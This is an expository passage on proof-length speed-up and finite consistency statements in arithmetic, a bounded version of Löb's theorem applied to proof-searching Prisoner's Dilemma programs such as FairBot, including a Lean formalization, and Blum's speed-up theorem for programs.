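- The two proofs together give a contradiction. If δ is less than 1/k and n is large, the combined proof has length below n.
- T can carry out this reasoning, so it has a short proof of Con(T, n) → φ.
- If T is consistent, φ is true and has no proof of length n^δ or less. But a proof of Con(T, n) with length n^ε, for an ε smaller than δ, would give such a proof.

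For the upper bound, Pudlák found a much shorter proof of Con(T, n) than the obvious one, which checks each of the exponentially many candidate proofs of length up to n. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each n it can define truth for sentences of logical depth at most n, using a formula of length polynomial in n. It can then show, for each length up to n in turn, that proofs of that length have only true conclusions, so none of them ends in 0 = 1. This argument has length polynomial in n for PA and ZF, and Pudlák reduced it to a constant multiple of n for suitable theories with finitely many axioms. That is close to optimal, because he also raised the lower bound to the order of n/(log n)² in a version of logic with a rule for naming objects.

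In T + Con(T), Con(T, n) is a special case of an axiom, and its proof has O(log n) symbols. The proof of Con(T, f(n)) is equally short if f is an increasing, provably total function whose values are easy to check, although T needs at least f(n)^δ symbols for some fixed δ > 0. For example, PA + Con(PA) has a short proof that PA has no contradiction of length up to J(1000), while every PA proof of this has length at least a fixed power of J(1000). Pudlák compares this with the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem. The speed-up here is smaller, since it exceeds only the functions that T proves total, and the enlarged theory has to prove Con(T), but the sentences are explicit and fairly natural.

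These bounds describe how proof length grows but give few actual numbers. In 1979, Friedman tried to find concrete values for systems close to mathematical practice. In *Goedel's Second*, a post to the FOM mailing list, he calls the status of such values "rather unclear". When proof length is measured in lines, even the growth is open. The polynomial upper bound still holds, but Buss lists the corresponding lower bound as an open problem, and it can fail for some ways of setting up PA.

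A theory can also get short proofs of finite consistency statements without proving any new theorem about the original subject. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) adds classes to ZF but proves exactly the same statements about sets. Let tower(n) be an exponential stack of n twos. According to Pudlák, GB proves Con(ZF, tower(n)) in O(n²) symbols, while every ZF proof has at least tower(n)^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. GB proves that a certain property holds of 0, that it holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, and that ZF has no contradiction of length x if x has the property. GB lacks the induction axiom needed to conclude that every number has the property, so it does not prove Con(ZF), but it can give short proofs that particular enormous numbers have it. Solovay showed that the speed-up of GB over ZF is at most an exponential tower whose height is proportional to √n, so in this case the speed-up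 has a computable limit.

### Can the old theory vouch for the new one?

Before adopting Con(T) as an axiom, a reasoner that uses T might want some assurance that T + Con(T) is consistent. T cannot prove this, but for each n it can prove Con(T + Con(T), n), if that statement is true, by checking all candidate proofs. The resulting proof has length exponential in n. Pudlák conjectured in 1986 that T has no proofs of these statements with length polynomial in n, although it does have polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n).

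The conjecture is open, and Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, explain that proving it would also show that P ≠ NP. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and coNP contains those for which every "no" answer has one. Whether a theory is free of contradictions up to length n is a coNP question, because a short contradiction certifies the answer "no". If NP and coNP were the same class, the answer "yes" would have short certificates too. A theory that could prove these certificates reliable would then have short proofs of finite consistency, even for theories stronger than itself. So the conjecture implies that the classes differ, and P ≠ NP follows.

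Freund and Pakhomov proved that PA does have polynomial proofs of finite consistency for one natural theory stronger than PA, namely PA + Con*(PA). Here Con*(PA) is the slow consistency statement, a weakened form of Con(PA) introduced by Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann. Let PA(x) be the part of PA that allows induction only for formulas up to complexity x. Con(PA) amounts to the claim that PA(x) is consistent for every x. Con*(PA) makes this claim only for those x at which a certain computable function F has a value. F has a value everywhere, but it grows so fast that PA cannot prove this. As a result, PA + Con*(PA) does not prove Con(PA), though it is stronger than PA because PA does not prove Con*(PA).

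PA can prove Con(PA + Con*(PA), n) using a number of symbols polynomial in n. The proof has two parts. First, a small fragment of PA proves that, for every x, if F(x) has a value, then PA + Con*(PA) has no contradiction of length up to x. Second, for each particular n, PA has a proof of length polynomial in n that F(n) has a value, although it cannot prove that F(n) has a value for all n. Together these give Con(PA + Con*(PA), n). According to Freund and Pakhomov, this method cannot refute Pudlák's conjecture, because the first part fails if one replaces Con*(PA) by Con(PA).

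Pavel Hrubeš had earlier found artificial examples of the same kind for theories with finitely many axioms. He used a diagonal construction to produce true sentences that T does not prove. For each such sentence, T can nevertheless prove, in length polynomial in n, that adding it yields no contradiction with a proof of length n or less. So checking the enlarged theory does not require long proofs merely because T cannot prove the new axiom. If the conjecture is true, it must be because of the strength of Con(T) in particular.

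### Adding trust in stages

PA proves Con(PA, n) for each n, but by the second incompleteness theorem it does not prove the axiom Con(PA), however short the proofs of the finite statements are. Second-order arithmetic does prove Con(PA), but a reasoner who relies on that proof has to trust a system that assumes more than PA does.

Adding a single axiom that asserts the consistency of the whole theory, including the axiom itself, does not avoid the problem, because the resulting theory is inconsistent. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence σ that PA proves equivalent to Con(PA + σ), so PA + σ asserts its own consistency. Since PA + σ is inconsistent exactly when PA proves ¬σ, Con(PA + σ) is equivalent to ¬□¬σ, and PA proves ¬σ ↔ □¬σ. This makes ¬σ a Henkin sentence, one provably equivalent to its own provability, so PA proves ¬σ by Löb's theorem and PA + σ is inconsistent. Every sentence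 then has a short proof in PA + σ. This is the largest possible speed-up, but it is useless because false sentences have short proofs too.

One can instead add consistency assumptions in stages. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ + Con(T₀), let T₂ be T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on. Each later theory assumes the consistency of the one before it, and none proves its own. If PA's theorems are true, then PA is consistent, so Con(PA) is true and T₁ proves only truths. The same reasoning applies at every later stage. The speed-up also recurs at every stage. For instance, T₁ needs at least f(n)^δ symbols to prove Con(T₁, f(n)), while T₂ needs only O(log n). The union of all the finite stages doesn't prove its own consistency either, and the process can continue from there.

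The stages can be much smaller than this. Freund (2016) proved in *Slow Reflection* that repeatedly adding slow consistency statements, in a version with a slightly shifted index, takes exactly ε₀ stages to get from PA to PA + Con(PA). Here ω is the length of the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on, and ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Shifting the index by one more reduces the number of stages to ω. Paula Henk and Fedor Pakhomov constructed another consistency statement that reaches Con(PA) in two steps. The amount of trust a reasoner adds at each stage is therefore largely a matter of choice.

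A consistent stage can become inconsistent when its own consistency statement is added. For example, let T be PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent if PA is. Con(T) is then true, but T proves its own inconsistency, so T + Con(T) is inconsistent. In general, T + Con(T) is consistent exactly when T does not prove its own inconsistency. This condition is stronger than the consistency of T, and a consistent T cannot prove that it holds.

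## What does Löb's theorem cost a reasoner with a limited proof budget?

Löb's theorem guarantees that PA proves φ whenever it proves □φ → φ, but it gives no length for the proof of φ. A reasoner that gives up after k symbols needs to know whether the proof fits within that limit. Proof length matters most in a game theory problem where two programs that read each other's code can cooperate if each finds a short proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem makes this cooperation possible, although it is usually an obstacle for agents that modify themselves.

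### The proof, line by line

Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), so ψ is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". PA can then prove each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by D1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by D2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2 again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
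7. □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.
8. ψ, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. □ψ, by D1, since lines 1 to 8 are a proof of ψ.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The assumption enters only at line 7. At line 9, the proof of φ has to include a verification, within PA, of its own first eight lines.

This check can also add the most length. Suppose the proof of □φ → φ has k symbols. Lines 1 to 6 depend on φ but not on that proof, and their length is polynomial in the length of φ. Line 7 adds the k symbols of that proof. Line 9 then verifies all the preceding lines, which adds length polynomial in their total length. The whole proof of φ therefore has length polynomial in k and the length of φ.

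### A version with budgets

A bounded version of Löb's theorem needs a single proof that covers every large k at once. Replacing □ with □ₖ for a fixed k is not enough. For any fixed k, PA proves □ₖ⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to the finite consistency statement Con(k), so if Löb's theorem held for that k, PA would prove ⊥.

Critch (2016) proposed a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, and a journal published it in 2019. Let S be a formal system such as PA, p(k) a formula about a number k, and f a computable function. Suppose S proves that, for every k above some k₁, if p(k) has a proof of length at most f(k), then p(k) holds. If f grows fast enough, S also proves that p(k) holds for every k above some k₂.

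How fast f must grow depends on what Critch calls the proof-expansion function, E. If a sentence has a proof of length n, then S can prove in at most E(n) symbols that such a proof exists. S must also be able to prove this fact about itself, which is a version of D3 that tracks proof length. For every constant c, f(k) must exceed E(c log k) for all sufficiently large k.

Repeating Löb's proof with budgets shows why this condition is there. The argument starts with a function g that eventually exceeds every multiple of log k, such as (log k)². The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of length at most g(k), then p(k)".

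- Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of length at most g(k). Combining it with the equivalence gives a proof of "if ψ(k) has a proof of length at most g(k), then p(k)". The extra cost is the O(log k) symbols needed to write k.
- S can also verify the supposed proof. This gives a proof, of length E(g(k)), that ψ(k) has a proof of length at most g(k).
- Together these two proofs yield p(k), with a total length of about g(k) + E(g(k)) + O(log k). If that is at most f(k), the assumption of the theorem applies and p(k) follows.
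- S has now shown, for all large k, that if ψ(k) has a proof of length at most g(k), then p(k). This is equivalent to ψ(k). The argument so far is one proof of some fixed length N, and applying it to a particular k adds O(log k) symbols.
- Once g(k) exceeds N + O(log k), ψ(k) therefore has a proof of length at most g(k). S can prove this as well, and p(k) follows.

So g has to grow faster than log k to leave room for the proof of ψ(k), and f has to grow faster than E(g(k)) to leave room for checking it. If E is a polynomial, f(k) = k is more than enough, because any power of log k eventually falls below k.

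### Two programs that prove each other cooperative

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Now suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it chooses. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will cooperate with its copy, but Critch calls such equality tests fragile, since one extra space in the other program's code is enough to prevent cooperation.

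The programs could instead run each other's code to see what it does. But if program A runs program B, B starts to run A, which runs B again, and no run ever finishes. Giving each program a small chance of acting without simulating the other ends the regress. According to *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), proponents consider this method more robust than one based on Löb's theorem.

With budget k, FairBot searches all proofs of length at most k for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search always ends because there are only finitely many proofs to try. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study the same program in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* under the name DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

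The outcome is less obvious when two copies of FairBot play each other. Both proof searches could consistently fail, since both programs would then defect and the statement that they cooperate would be false. Both could also consistently succeed, since the statement would then be true. One might expect failure, because proving that the other program cooperates would seem to require proving that it finds a proof, and so on without end.

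By bounded Löb, FairBot cooperates with its copy when k is large enough. Let p(k) be "FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of length at most k, the search finds it and FairBot cooperates, so p(k) is true. S can prove this implication from the program's code with a single argument that covers every k, which is the assumption of Critch's theorem with f(k) = k. So S has a single proof that p(k) holds for all k above some k₂. Applying that proof to a particular k takes a fixed number of symbols plus O(log k). For large enough k this total is less than k, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

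This proof uses the general fact that the search finds any proof within its budget, rather than following the search step by step. The sentence ψ(k) replaces the endless chain of proofs about proofs. For very small k the programs defect, because a proof of p(k) must contain p(k) itself, which alone exceeds the budget.

The argument also works for two FairBots written differently. Let p(k) now be the statement that both cooperate. Each program needs a proof of its own half of p(k), and deriving that half from a proof of the whole adds O(log k) symbols. Choosing f(k) slightly smaller than k leaves room for them, and f still grows fast enough.

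If S is sound, a defector cannot exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof in S that its opponent cooperates. If the opponent always halts, S only needs to be consistent, because S can prove what the opponent does by tracing its run, and a proof of the opposite would make S inconsistent. Levine credits the original theorem, for a FairBot with no limit on its proof search, to Bárász, Christiano and four colleagues, who published it in 2014.

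Löb's theorem can produce defection just as easily. Duclaux and colleagues analyse a program, DIMCID, that defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. An implication holds whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects is nearly a proof of that implication. So if DIMCID provably defects, it does defect, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem it defects for all large k, whatever its opponent does. This contradicts a published example in which DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

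### The gap in the published proof

In July 2026 Levine used Anthropic's Claude Fable to produce a list of open problems for mathematicians, then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to audit it. While checking a problem about the bounded version of Löb's theorem, Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch posted a corrected hypothesis on X on 28 July.

Levine does not write out the corrected hypothesis, but asks in a related open problem in the same paper for the "internal domination" that the theorem requires. The phrase fits a weak point in the proof. The growth condition is stated outside S, as a fact about f, but the proof uses the inequalities about f(k) and g(k) in reasoning that S itself must carry out. S must therefore prove that f(k) exceeds the required length for all large k, and a statement of this kind may be true but unprovable in S.

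A simple example shows that the theorem fails without a condition like this. Let p(k) be the statement that no number below k codes a PA proof of a contradiction, and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise. If PA is consistent, f(k) equals k for every k, so f grows as fast as the theorem requires.

PA proves that if p(k) has a proof of length at most f(k), then p(k) is true, because f(k) is 0 when p(k) is false, and no proof has length 0. If the theorem applied to this f, there would be a k₂ for which PA proves that p(k) holds for all k above k₂. But this amounts to Con(PA), which PA does not prove. The theorem does not apply because PA cannot prove that f grows, since it cannot rule out that f(k) is 0 from some point on.

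Two FairBots still cooperate, because their budget function is f(k) = k and, if E is a polynomial, PA can prove that k eventually exceeds E((log k)²). The missing condition matters for unusual definitions of f, or for systems in which E grows so fast that S cannot prove the comparison.

### What Lean has checked

Lean is a proof assistant, a program whose small kernel checks every step of a proof. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), an earlier workshop paper by Duclaux and colleagues, covered nine programs and used hand-written, machine-checked proofs of how each pair plays. Levine describes the paper's proof system as a bespoke calculus, so the paper's version of bounded Löb did not establish the theorem for ordinary PA.

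The later paper by Duclaux and colleagues uses a system much closer to PA. Its language adds two constants to the symbols of arithmetic, one for cooperation and one for defection. Its axioms are those of PA plus an axiom stating that one constant equals 0 and the other 1, without fixing which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in its derivation, where every step includes all the formulas it uses, written out in full. A proof is therefore at least as long as the sentence it proves.

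Lean has checked bounded Löb for this system in the case f(k) = k. The theorem says that if S proves, for all k above some k₁, that φ(k) holds whenever it has a proof of length at most k, then there is a k₂ such that φ(k) has a proof of length at most k for every k above k₂. Lean has also checked that two copies of DupocBot cooperate for all large k. The formalization does not cover Critch's theorem for general f, with its corrected hypothesis. But two identical FairBots need only the case f(k) = k, and S can prove the required growth in that case.

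The hardest part was bounding E, the work needed to check a proof inside the system. Earlier work had assumed that E is linear, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough for their S. This step takes up about 96,000 of the formalization's 159,000 lines. The argument still works with such a high degree because it applies E only to proofs whose length is a power of log k.

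AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean source. This matters little for correctness, because Lean's kernel checks every proof and the project adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones. Readers still have to trust that the definitions of proof length, bounded provability and program behaviour match the intended concepts. Duclaux and colleagues list ten such definitions, which rest on an existing Lean library for mathematical logic.

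Some of the checked results need no estimate of proof length. CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, is DupocBot with the two actions exchanged. The same exchange turns any proof in S into an equally long proof about the exchanged programs, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the budget. This settled an open problem for S.

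### Could the threshold be a non-standard number?

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that Critch's theorem might well be correct but doubted that it applied to real programs. PA has non-standard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number, and no first-order theory can exclude them. Stevens argued that if a reasoner might be working in such a model, the threshold k₂ might be one of the extra numbers. Two FairBots with any ordinary budget could then fail to find the proof, and their search would look infinite from the outside.

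The objection fails because Stevens interprets the whole theorem, including the threshold, inside a non-standard model. The theorem is a statement about S made from outside S, and k₂ is an ordinary number that one can write into the S proof as a numeral. For each ordinary k above k₂, the proof of p(k) is an ordinary finite string, so a program that tries every string up to the required length will find it, whatever other models PA has. The threshold and the proof lengths are also ordinary natural numbers in the version that Lean checked.

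Although k₂ is an ordinary number, it could still be far too large for any computer, and no one has given a useful value for it.

### The least overhead

In problem MAIS-01, Levine asks how much longer a Löbian proof has to be than the proof of its premise. Suppose S proves □φ → φ in at most k symbols. The problem is to find the smallest function of k and the length of φ that always bounds the length of the shortest proof of φ. For PA, the ten-line proof shows that some polynomial bound exists, but it doesn't give the best exponent or explicit constants. Levine says that an explicit polynomial bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

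Another part of the problem is to find an explicit threshold, for a specific proof system and coding, above which two copies of FairBot cooperate. A rough calculation shows how much the threshold depends on these details. Take g(k) = (log₂ k)² and ignore all other constants. If E(n) = n, then k exceeds E(g(k)) from just above k = 16. If E(n) = n¹⁶, then k must exceed (log₂ k)³², which, apart from very small k, happens only above k = 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. These thresholds come from this particular proof, and two FairBots may well cooperate at much smaller budgets.

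Levine suggests starting by writing two specific programs, running a bounded proof search in a weak system, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for a family of programs would show whether this threshold appears to grow polynomially with the length of their code.

Even a small threshold would not make FairBot practical, because FairBot still has to find the proof. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical, and they determine what the programs do by proof rather than by running them. The search takes even more computation against a defector, because it fails only after using up its whole budget.

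### Proving that a search failed

There can be a short proof that a search succeeds, as there is for two FairBots. It is harder to prove that a search fails. A program that searches for proofs up to length k will fail if there are none, but another program may need a proof of that failure within the same budget.

Such a proof cannot always exist. One counterexample is a program that searches for a proof in S, of length k or less, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, the search fails and the program defects. The statement that it defects is then true because it has no short proof, as is Solovay's sentence Φ.

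The search in this example is for a proof of a true sentence. The case of a false sentence, where the search's failure might seem easier to prove, is open. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called CupodTrollBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot, and cooperates otherwise. When the opponent is DupocBot, that sentence is false, so a sound S does not prove it and CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which requires proving that a search with the same budget k fails.

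S can easily prove that the two programs' codes differ, so a proof that they are the same would produce a contradiction of length slightly more than k. If S could assume that it has no such contradiction, it could prove that the search fails. Conversely, a contradiction of length slightly less than k would give a proof of every short sentence, including the false one that the codes are the same. So a proof that the search fails also proves that S has no contradiction up to about length k. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot's proof fits within k symbols, S proves its own consistency up to length k − O(log k) in at most k + O((log k)²) symbols.

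Whether S can prove its consistency up to length n in about n symbols appears to be an open question. The known lower bound of n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0, does not rule it out. CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot either way, but DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs in the Lean library, nine have outcomes that depend on questions of this kind. Lean has checked the outcomes of the other 69.

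A stronger theory would make the proof short. In S + Con(S), proving that S has no contradiction up to length n takes only O(log n) symbols. If DupocBot searched for proofs in S + Con(S), it could therefore show, for large k, that CupodTrollBot's search in S fails, and it would cooperate. If CupodTrollBot also searched in S + Con(S), DupocBot would face the same difficulty again, because it would need a short proof that S + Con(S) is consistent up to about length k.

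## Why do some problems have no fastest program?

No consistent theory that extends PA has the shortest possible proofs of its own theorems, because adding any sentence it does not prove shortens some of those proofs by more than any computable function can bound. Programs can have a similar limit even though the function they compute stays fixed. Blum proved in 1967 that some computable functions have no fastest program, even up to a constant factor.

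### What the theorem states

Blum's speed-up theorem holds for every Blum complexity measure, such as time or memory. For every computable function r, there is a computable function f such that, for any program Pᵢ that computes f, another program Pⱼ also computes f and satisfies r(Cⱼ(n)) ≤ Cᵢ(n) for all but finitely many inputs n, where Cᵢ(n) is the complexity of running Pᵢ on input n. Logicians say that such a function f has r-speed-up.

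Hartmanis and Hopcroft use the example r(x) = 2ˣ. With this r, if a program for f takes T(n) steps, another takes at most log₂ T(n) steps on all sufficiently large inputs. The theorem applies to the second program too, so a third takes at most log₂ log₂ T(n) steps, and so on without end. On an input where the first program takes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, the next three would take at most 65,536, 16 and 4 steps, provided that these improvements have already taken effect at that input. The number of steps is a whole number, so on any single input it can fall only finitely many times, and the later improvements therefore take effect only at larger and larger inputs.

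The theorem implies that a better program can outweigh any difference in hardware speed. Hartmanis and Hopcroft imagine a very fast computer and another that performs one operation every hundred years. Some computable function bounds the running times on each machine in terms of those on the other. If r grows faster than this function, then for every program that computes f on the fast machine, there is another that computes f in less time on the slow machine, for all large enough inputs.

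### The proof

Van Emde Boas (1975) remarks in *Ten Years of Speedup* that the theorem is easy to state but has no easy proof. Hartmanis and Hopcroft simplify the proof by measuring how much memory a program uses, since a machine can reuse the same memory for successive calculations. The version below combines their idea with a rule van Emde Boas uses for cancelling programs.

Let Cᵢ(n) be the number of tape cells that Pᵢ uses on input n. Assume that r is increasing, grows at least as fast as 2ˣ, and is simple enough for a machine to mark off exactly r(n) cells. These assumptions lose no generality, because a larger r only makes the theorem stronger. Let h(1) = 1 and h(n + 1) = r(h(n)) + 1. For r(x) = 2ˣ, the first five values of h are 1, 3, 9, 513 and 2⁵¹³ + 1.

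1. Call Pᵢ too cheap on an input n > i if it halts there using fewer than h(n − i) cells. By Blum's second axiom, an algorithm can check this.
2. To compute f(n), find every program among P₁, …, Pₙ₋₁ that is too cheap on n but was not too cheap on any earlier input. Cancel these programs, and let f(n) be one more than the largest of their outputs on n. If there are none, let f(n) = 0. This rule cancels each program at most once.
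3. A program Pᵢ that computes f is never too cheap. If it were, then at the first such input n the rule would make f(n) larger than Pᵢ's output. So Pᵢ uses at least h(n − i) cells on every n > i.
4. For any k, the first k programs affect f on at most k inputs. Store the values of f on those inputs in a table. On all other inputs, compute f by testing only the programs after Pₖ. The largest limit in these tests is h(n − k − 1), and the tests can share the same cells. Simulating another program takes some extra memory, but for large n everything fits within h(n − k) cells.
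5. Given a program Pᵢ for f, apply step 4 with k = i + 1. The resulting program uses at most h(n − i − 1) cells for large n, while Pᵢ uses at least h(n − i), which is more than r(h(n − i − 1)).

Leaving out a few programs saves so much space because the earliest ones take the most space to test. With r(x) = 2ˣ and n = 6, the limits for P₁ to P₅ are 2⁵¹³ + 1, 513, 9, 3 and 1 cells. Skipping P₁ alone cuts the largest limit to 513 cells.

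The result carries over to any other measure D because any two measures bound each other. If the costs grow at least as fast as n, then for some increasing computable R, Cᵢ(n) ≤ R(Dᵢ(n)) and Dᵢ(n) ≤ R(Cᵢ(n)) for all large n. Applying the proof with R(r(R(x))) in place of r gives R(r(Dⱼ(n))) ≤ R(r(R(Cⱼ(n)))) ≤ Cᵢ(n) ≤ R(Dᵢ(n)) for large n, and so r(Dⱼ(n)) ≤ Dᵢ(n).

For a smaller speed-up, f can grow more slowly. Sheffield, in a blog post on the theorem, sets the limit for the i-th program at 2^(2^(n−i)) steps. Raising i by one takes the square root of this limit, so for every program that solves the resulting yes-or-no problem, another takes only about the square root of its time. The problem is solvable in doubly exponential time. Speed-up can also occur at much shorter running times. Van Emde Boas reports a 1972 theorem of Schnorr and Stumpf showing that some programs whose running time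 is barely more than log n have alternatives that are faster by more than any constant factor. Since log n is roughly the number of digits in the input n, this running time is close to the time needed just to read the input.

The space needed to compute f still has lower bounds. In the proof above, every program for f eventually uses far more than h(n/2) cells. According to *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), every computable predicate has a computable function that sets a lower limit on the space its programs can use, but no program reaches this limit if the predicate has speed-up.

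### Where the self-reference is

The rule for f runs through a list of all programs, including the programs for f. This is the only self-reference required in the proof. Step 3 depends on it, because if a program for f ran too fast, f would have to differ from itself.

The programs that compute f need no information about themselves. The program in step 4 simulates programs from a list, which on large inputs may well include its own code. But it processes that code like any other entry and never has to identify it as its own. A program that computed f by an entirely different method, without simulating anything, would be subject to the same lower bound, because the bound follows from the program's outputs.

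Blum's original proof used a stronger form of self-reference. Young's *Easy constructions in complexity theory* (1973) gives a simplified proof that still defines a function partly from the running times of its own program on earlier inputs. The definition is circular, and the recursion theorem is the usual way to justify it. Hartmanis and Hopcroft avoid the circularity by fixing h in advance.

Asperti, in *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework*, avoids the recursion theorem for a broader class of measures. He defines a family of functions for an arbitrary bound h, works out the resources needed to compute them, and then chooses an h that exceeds this amount. As a result, if r is primitive recursive, f can be primitive recursive too. So speed-up occurs even among the primitive recursive functions, where there is no universal program and no recursion theorem. Asperti checked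 the argument in the proof assistant Matita, for a version of the theorem in which the faster program may give wrong answers on finitely many inputs.

### Comparing costs across inputs

In Blum's theorem, r relates the resources that two programs use on the same input. *Computational speed-up by effective operators* (Meyer and Fischer, 1972) replaces r with any total effective operator, a computable procedure that turns one whole function into another. The operator's value at n can then depend on the resources the faster program uses on inputs other than n.

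One example is self-composition, where the faster program satisfies Cⱼ(Cⱼ(n)) ≤ Cᵢ(n) for all but finitely many n. If Pᵢ took 2^(2ⁿ) steps, a program for f that took 2ⁿ steps would meet this condition. No r fixed in advance guarantees such an improvement, because the running times of programs for f may grow faster than r.

### Finding the faster program

Step 4 shows that a correct table exists but gives no way to compute it. Testing one input after another eventually reveals whether Pᵢ runs too fast on some input, if it does, but no finite number of tests can establish that it never does, so one never knows whether the table is complete. In van Emde Boas's experience, readers new to the proof often overlook this and think the speed-up is effective, meaning that an algorithm can carry it out.

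A single number can replace the table. The program stores how many of the first k programs the rule ever cancels, runs the slow tests until it has found that many, and then stops testing. The correct number is between 0 and k, so one of k + 1 known candidates is the faster program. If the stored number is too low, the program stops testing too early and may give wrong answers on up to k inputs. If the number is too high, the program never stops testing and is no faster.

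Blum (1971), in *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms*, proved that if r grows fast enough, no algorithm can turn every program for f into an r-faster one. This is true of every total function f.

Blum's 1967 paper also shows that, for large enough r, no program can list programs for f so that every program for f has an r-faster one on the list. Hartmanis and Hopcroft sketch the proof for memory. If such a list existed, one could build a machine that marks off two cells, generates as much of the list as fits in half of the marked space, and runs the listed programs one after another within that space. If none of them finishes, the machine marks off two more cells and tries again. This machine computes f in about as little memory as any program on the list, so no program on the list is much faster than it.

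Blum at first thought that the result about lists also ruled out an algorithm for speed-up, a mistake he acknowledged in 1971. Such an algorithm, applied repeatedly to one program, would produce a list of faster and faster programs. But the machine that runs the whole list is a new program, and the list need not contain a program faster than it.

The result about lists does restrict what a reasoner can prove. A program can list all the programs that PA proves to compute f. If PA is sound, they all do compute f, so some program for f has no much faster rival among them. Its faster rivals exist, but PA cannot prove that they are correct. (The general search algorithm in Hutter (2001), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, is consistent with Blum's theorem because it ignores programs without a correctness proof.)

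One can mechanically make a Turing machine faster by any constant factor by giving it a larger alphabet. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) recalls this result, known as the linear speed-up theorem. Larger gains can also be made mechanically if finitely many errors are allowed. Blum proved in 1971 that, for large enough r, if every program for f has an r-faster rival that is wrong on at most finitely many inputs, then an algorithm can find such rivals. The new program searches for a faster one as it runs and can make only finitely many errors before the search succeeds, although there is no general way to tell when the errors have stopped.

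### Does speed-up concern programming?

Schnorr titled a 1973 paper "Does the Computational Speed-up Concern Programming?" One reason to answer no is that the speed-up is guaranteed only on "all but finitely many inputs". Van Emde Boas says that a program that becomes faster only on inputs above 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is worthless in practice. Hartmanis and Hopcroft concede this too, since programmers usually want the value of a function on one input or over a finite range.

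A program can store the missing information as a full table or as only a count. With the full table, it is efficient on nearly all inputs, but no one can predict its size. With only the count, it is small but slow on an initial stretch of inputs of unknown length. Schnorr proved that this trade-off is unavoidable. For large enough r, no function with r-speed-up has a computable bound b such that, for every program Pᵢ that computes the function, one of the first b(i) programs also computes it and is r-faster on all but at most b(i) inputs.

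In *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups*, Helm and Young construct a function for which every program has a faster alternative. For all but finitely many n, the alternative takes less time on input n + 1 than the original takes on n. No computable function of the original program bounds the size of the smallest such alternative, so a programmer has no general method for limiting the search to a finite set of candidates.

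The other reason for doubt is that f is artificial. It is built only to be difficult for every program on a list, and no one would want its values for their own sake. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* likewise contrasts Blum's artificial function with natural computational tasks. Speed-up is also far from universal. Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that, in every measure, there are functions of arbitrarily high complexity with a program that no other program beats by more than a certain fixed computable amount.

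*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports a widespread opinion that no natural problem has Blum speed-up and that natural problems generally have programs that are optimal up to a constant factor. This has been proved for some problems but not in general. Sheffield gives the example of matrix multiplication, where the best known running times have fallen repeatedly. A randomised check can verify a product of two n × n matrices in about n² steps, and a universal search that uses this check is asymptotically optimal among randomised algorithms. The check allows a program to verify an answer without establishing that the method that produced it is correct in general, and nobody has a comparable check for the values of Blum's f.

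### Program speed-up and proof speed-up

Blum's theorem concerns many programs for one function, whereas proof speed-up concerns many theorems in two theories. Van Emde Boas compares them by treating a theory T as a program that halts exactly on T's theorems, with the length of the shortest proof as its cost. This cost satisfies Blum's axioms if length is measured in symbols, but it can violate the second axiom if length is measured in lines.

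On this picture, T + α is a program that halts on more inputs than T does, so it computes a different partial function and cannot be a faster program for the same one. Michael Arbib investigated in the 1960s whether proof speed-up is an instance of Blum's phenomenon, and van Emde Boas reports that it does not seem to be. Van Emde Boas traces proof speed-up to a much simpler lemma. If program Q halts wherever program P does, and no program can list the inputs on which only Q halts, then for every computable function r there are infinitely many inputs on which P halts but its complexity exceeds r applied to Q's complexity.

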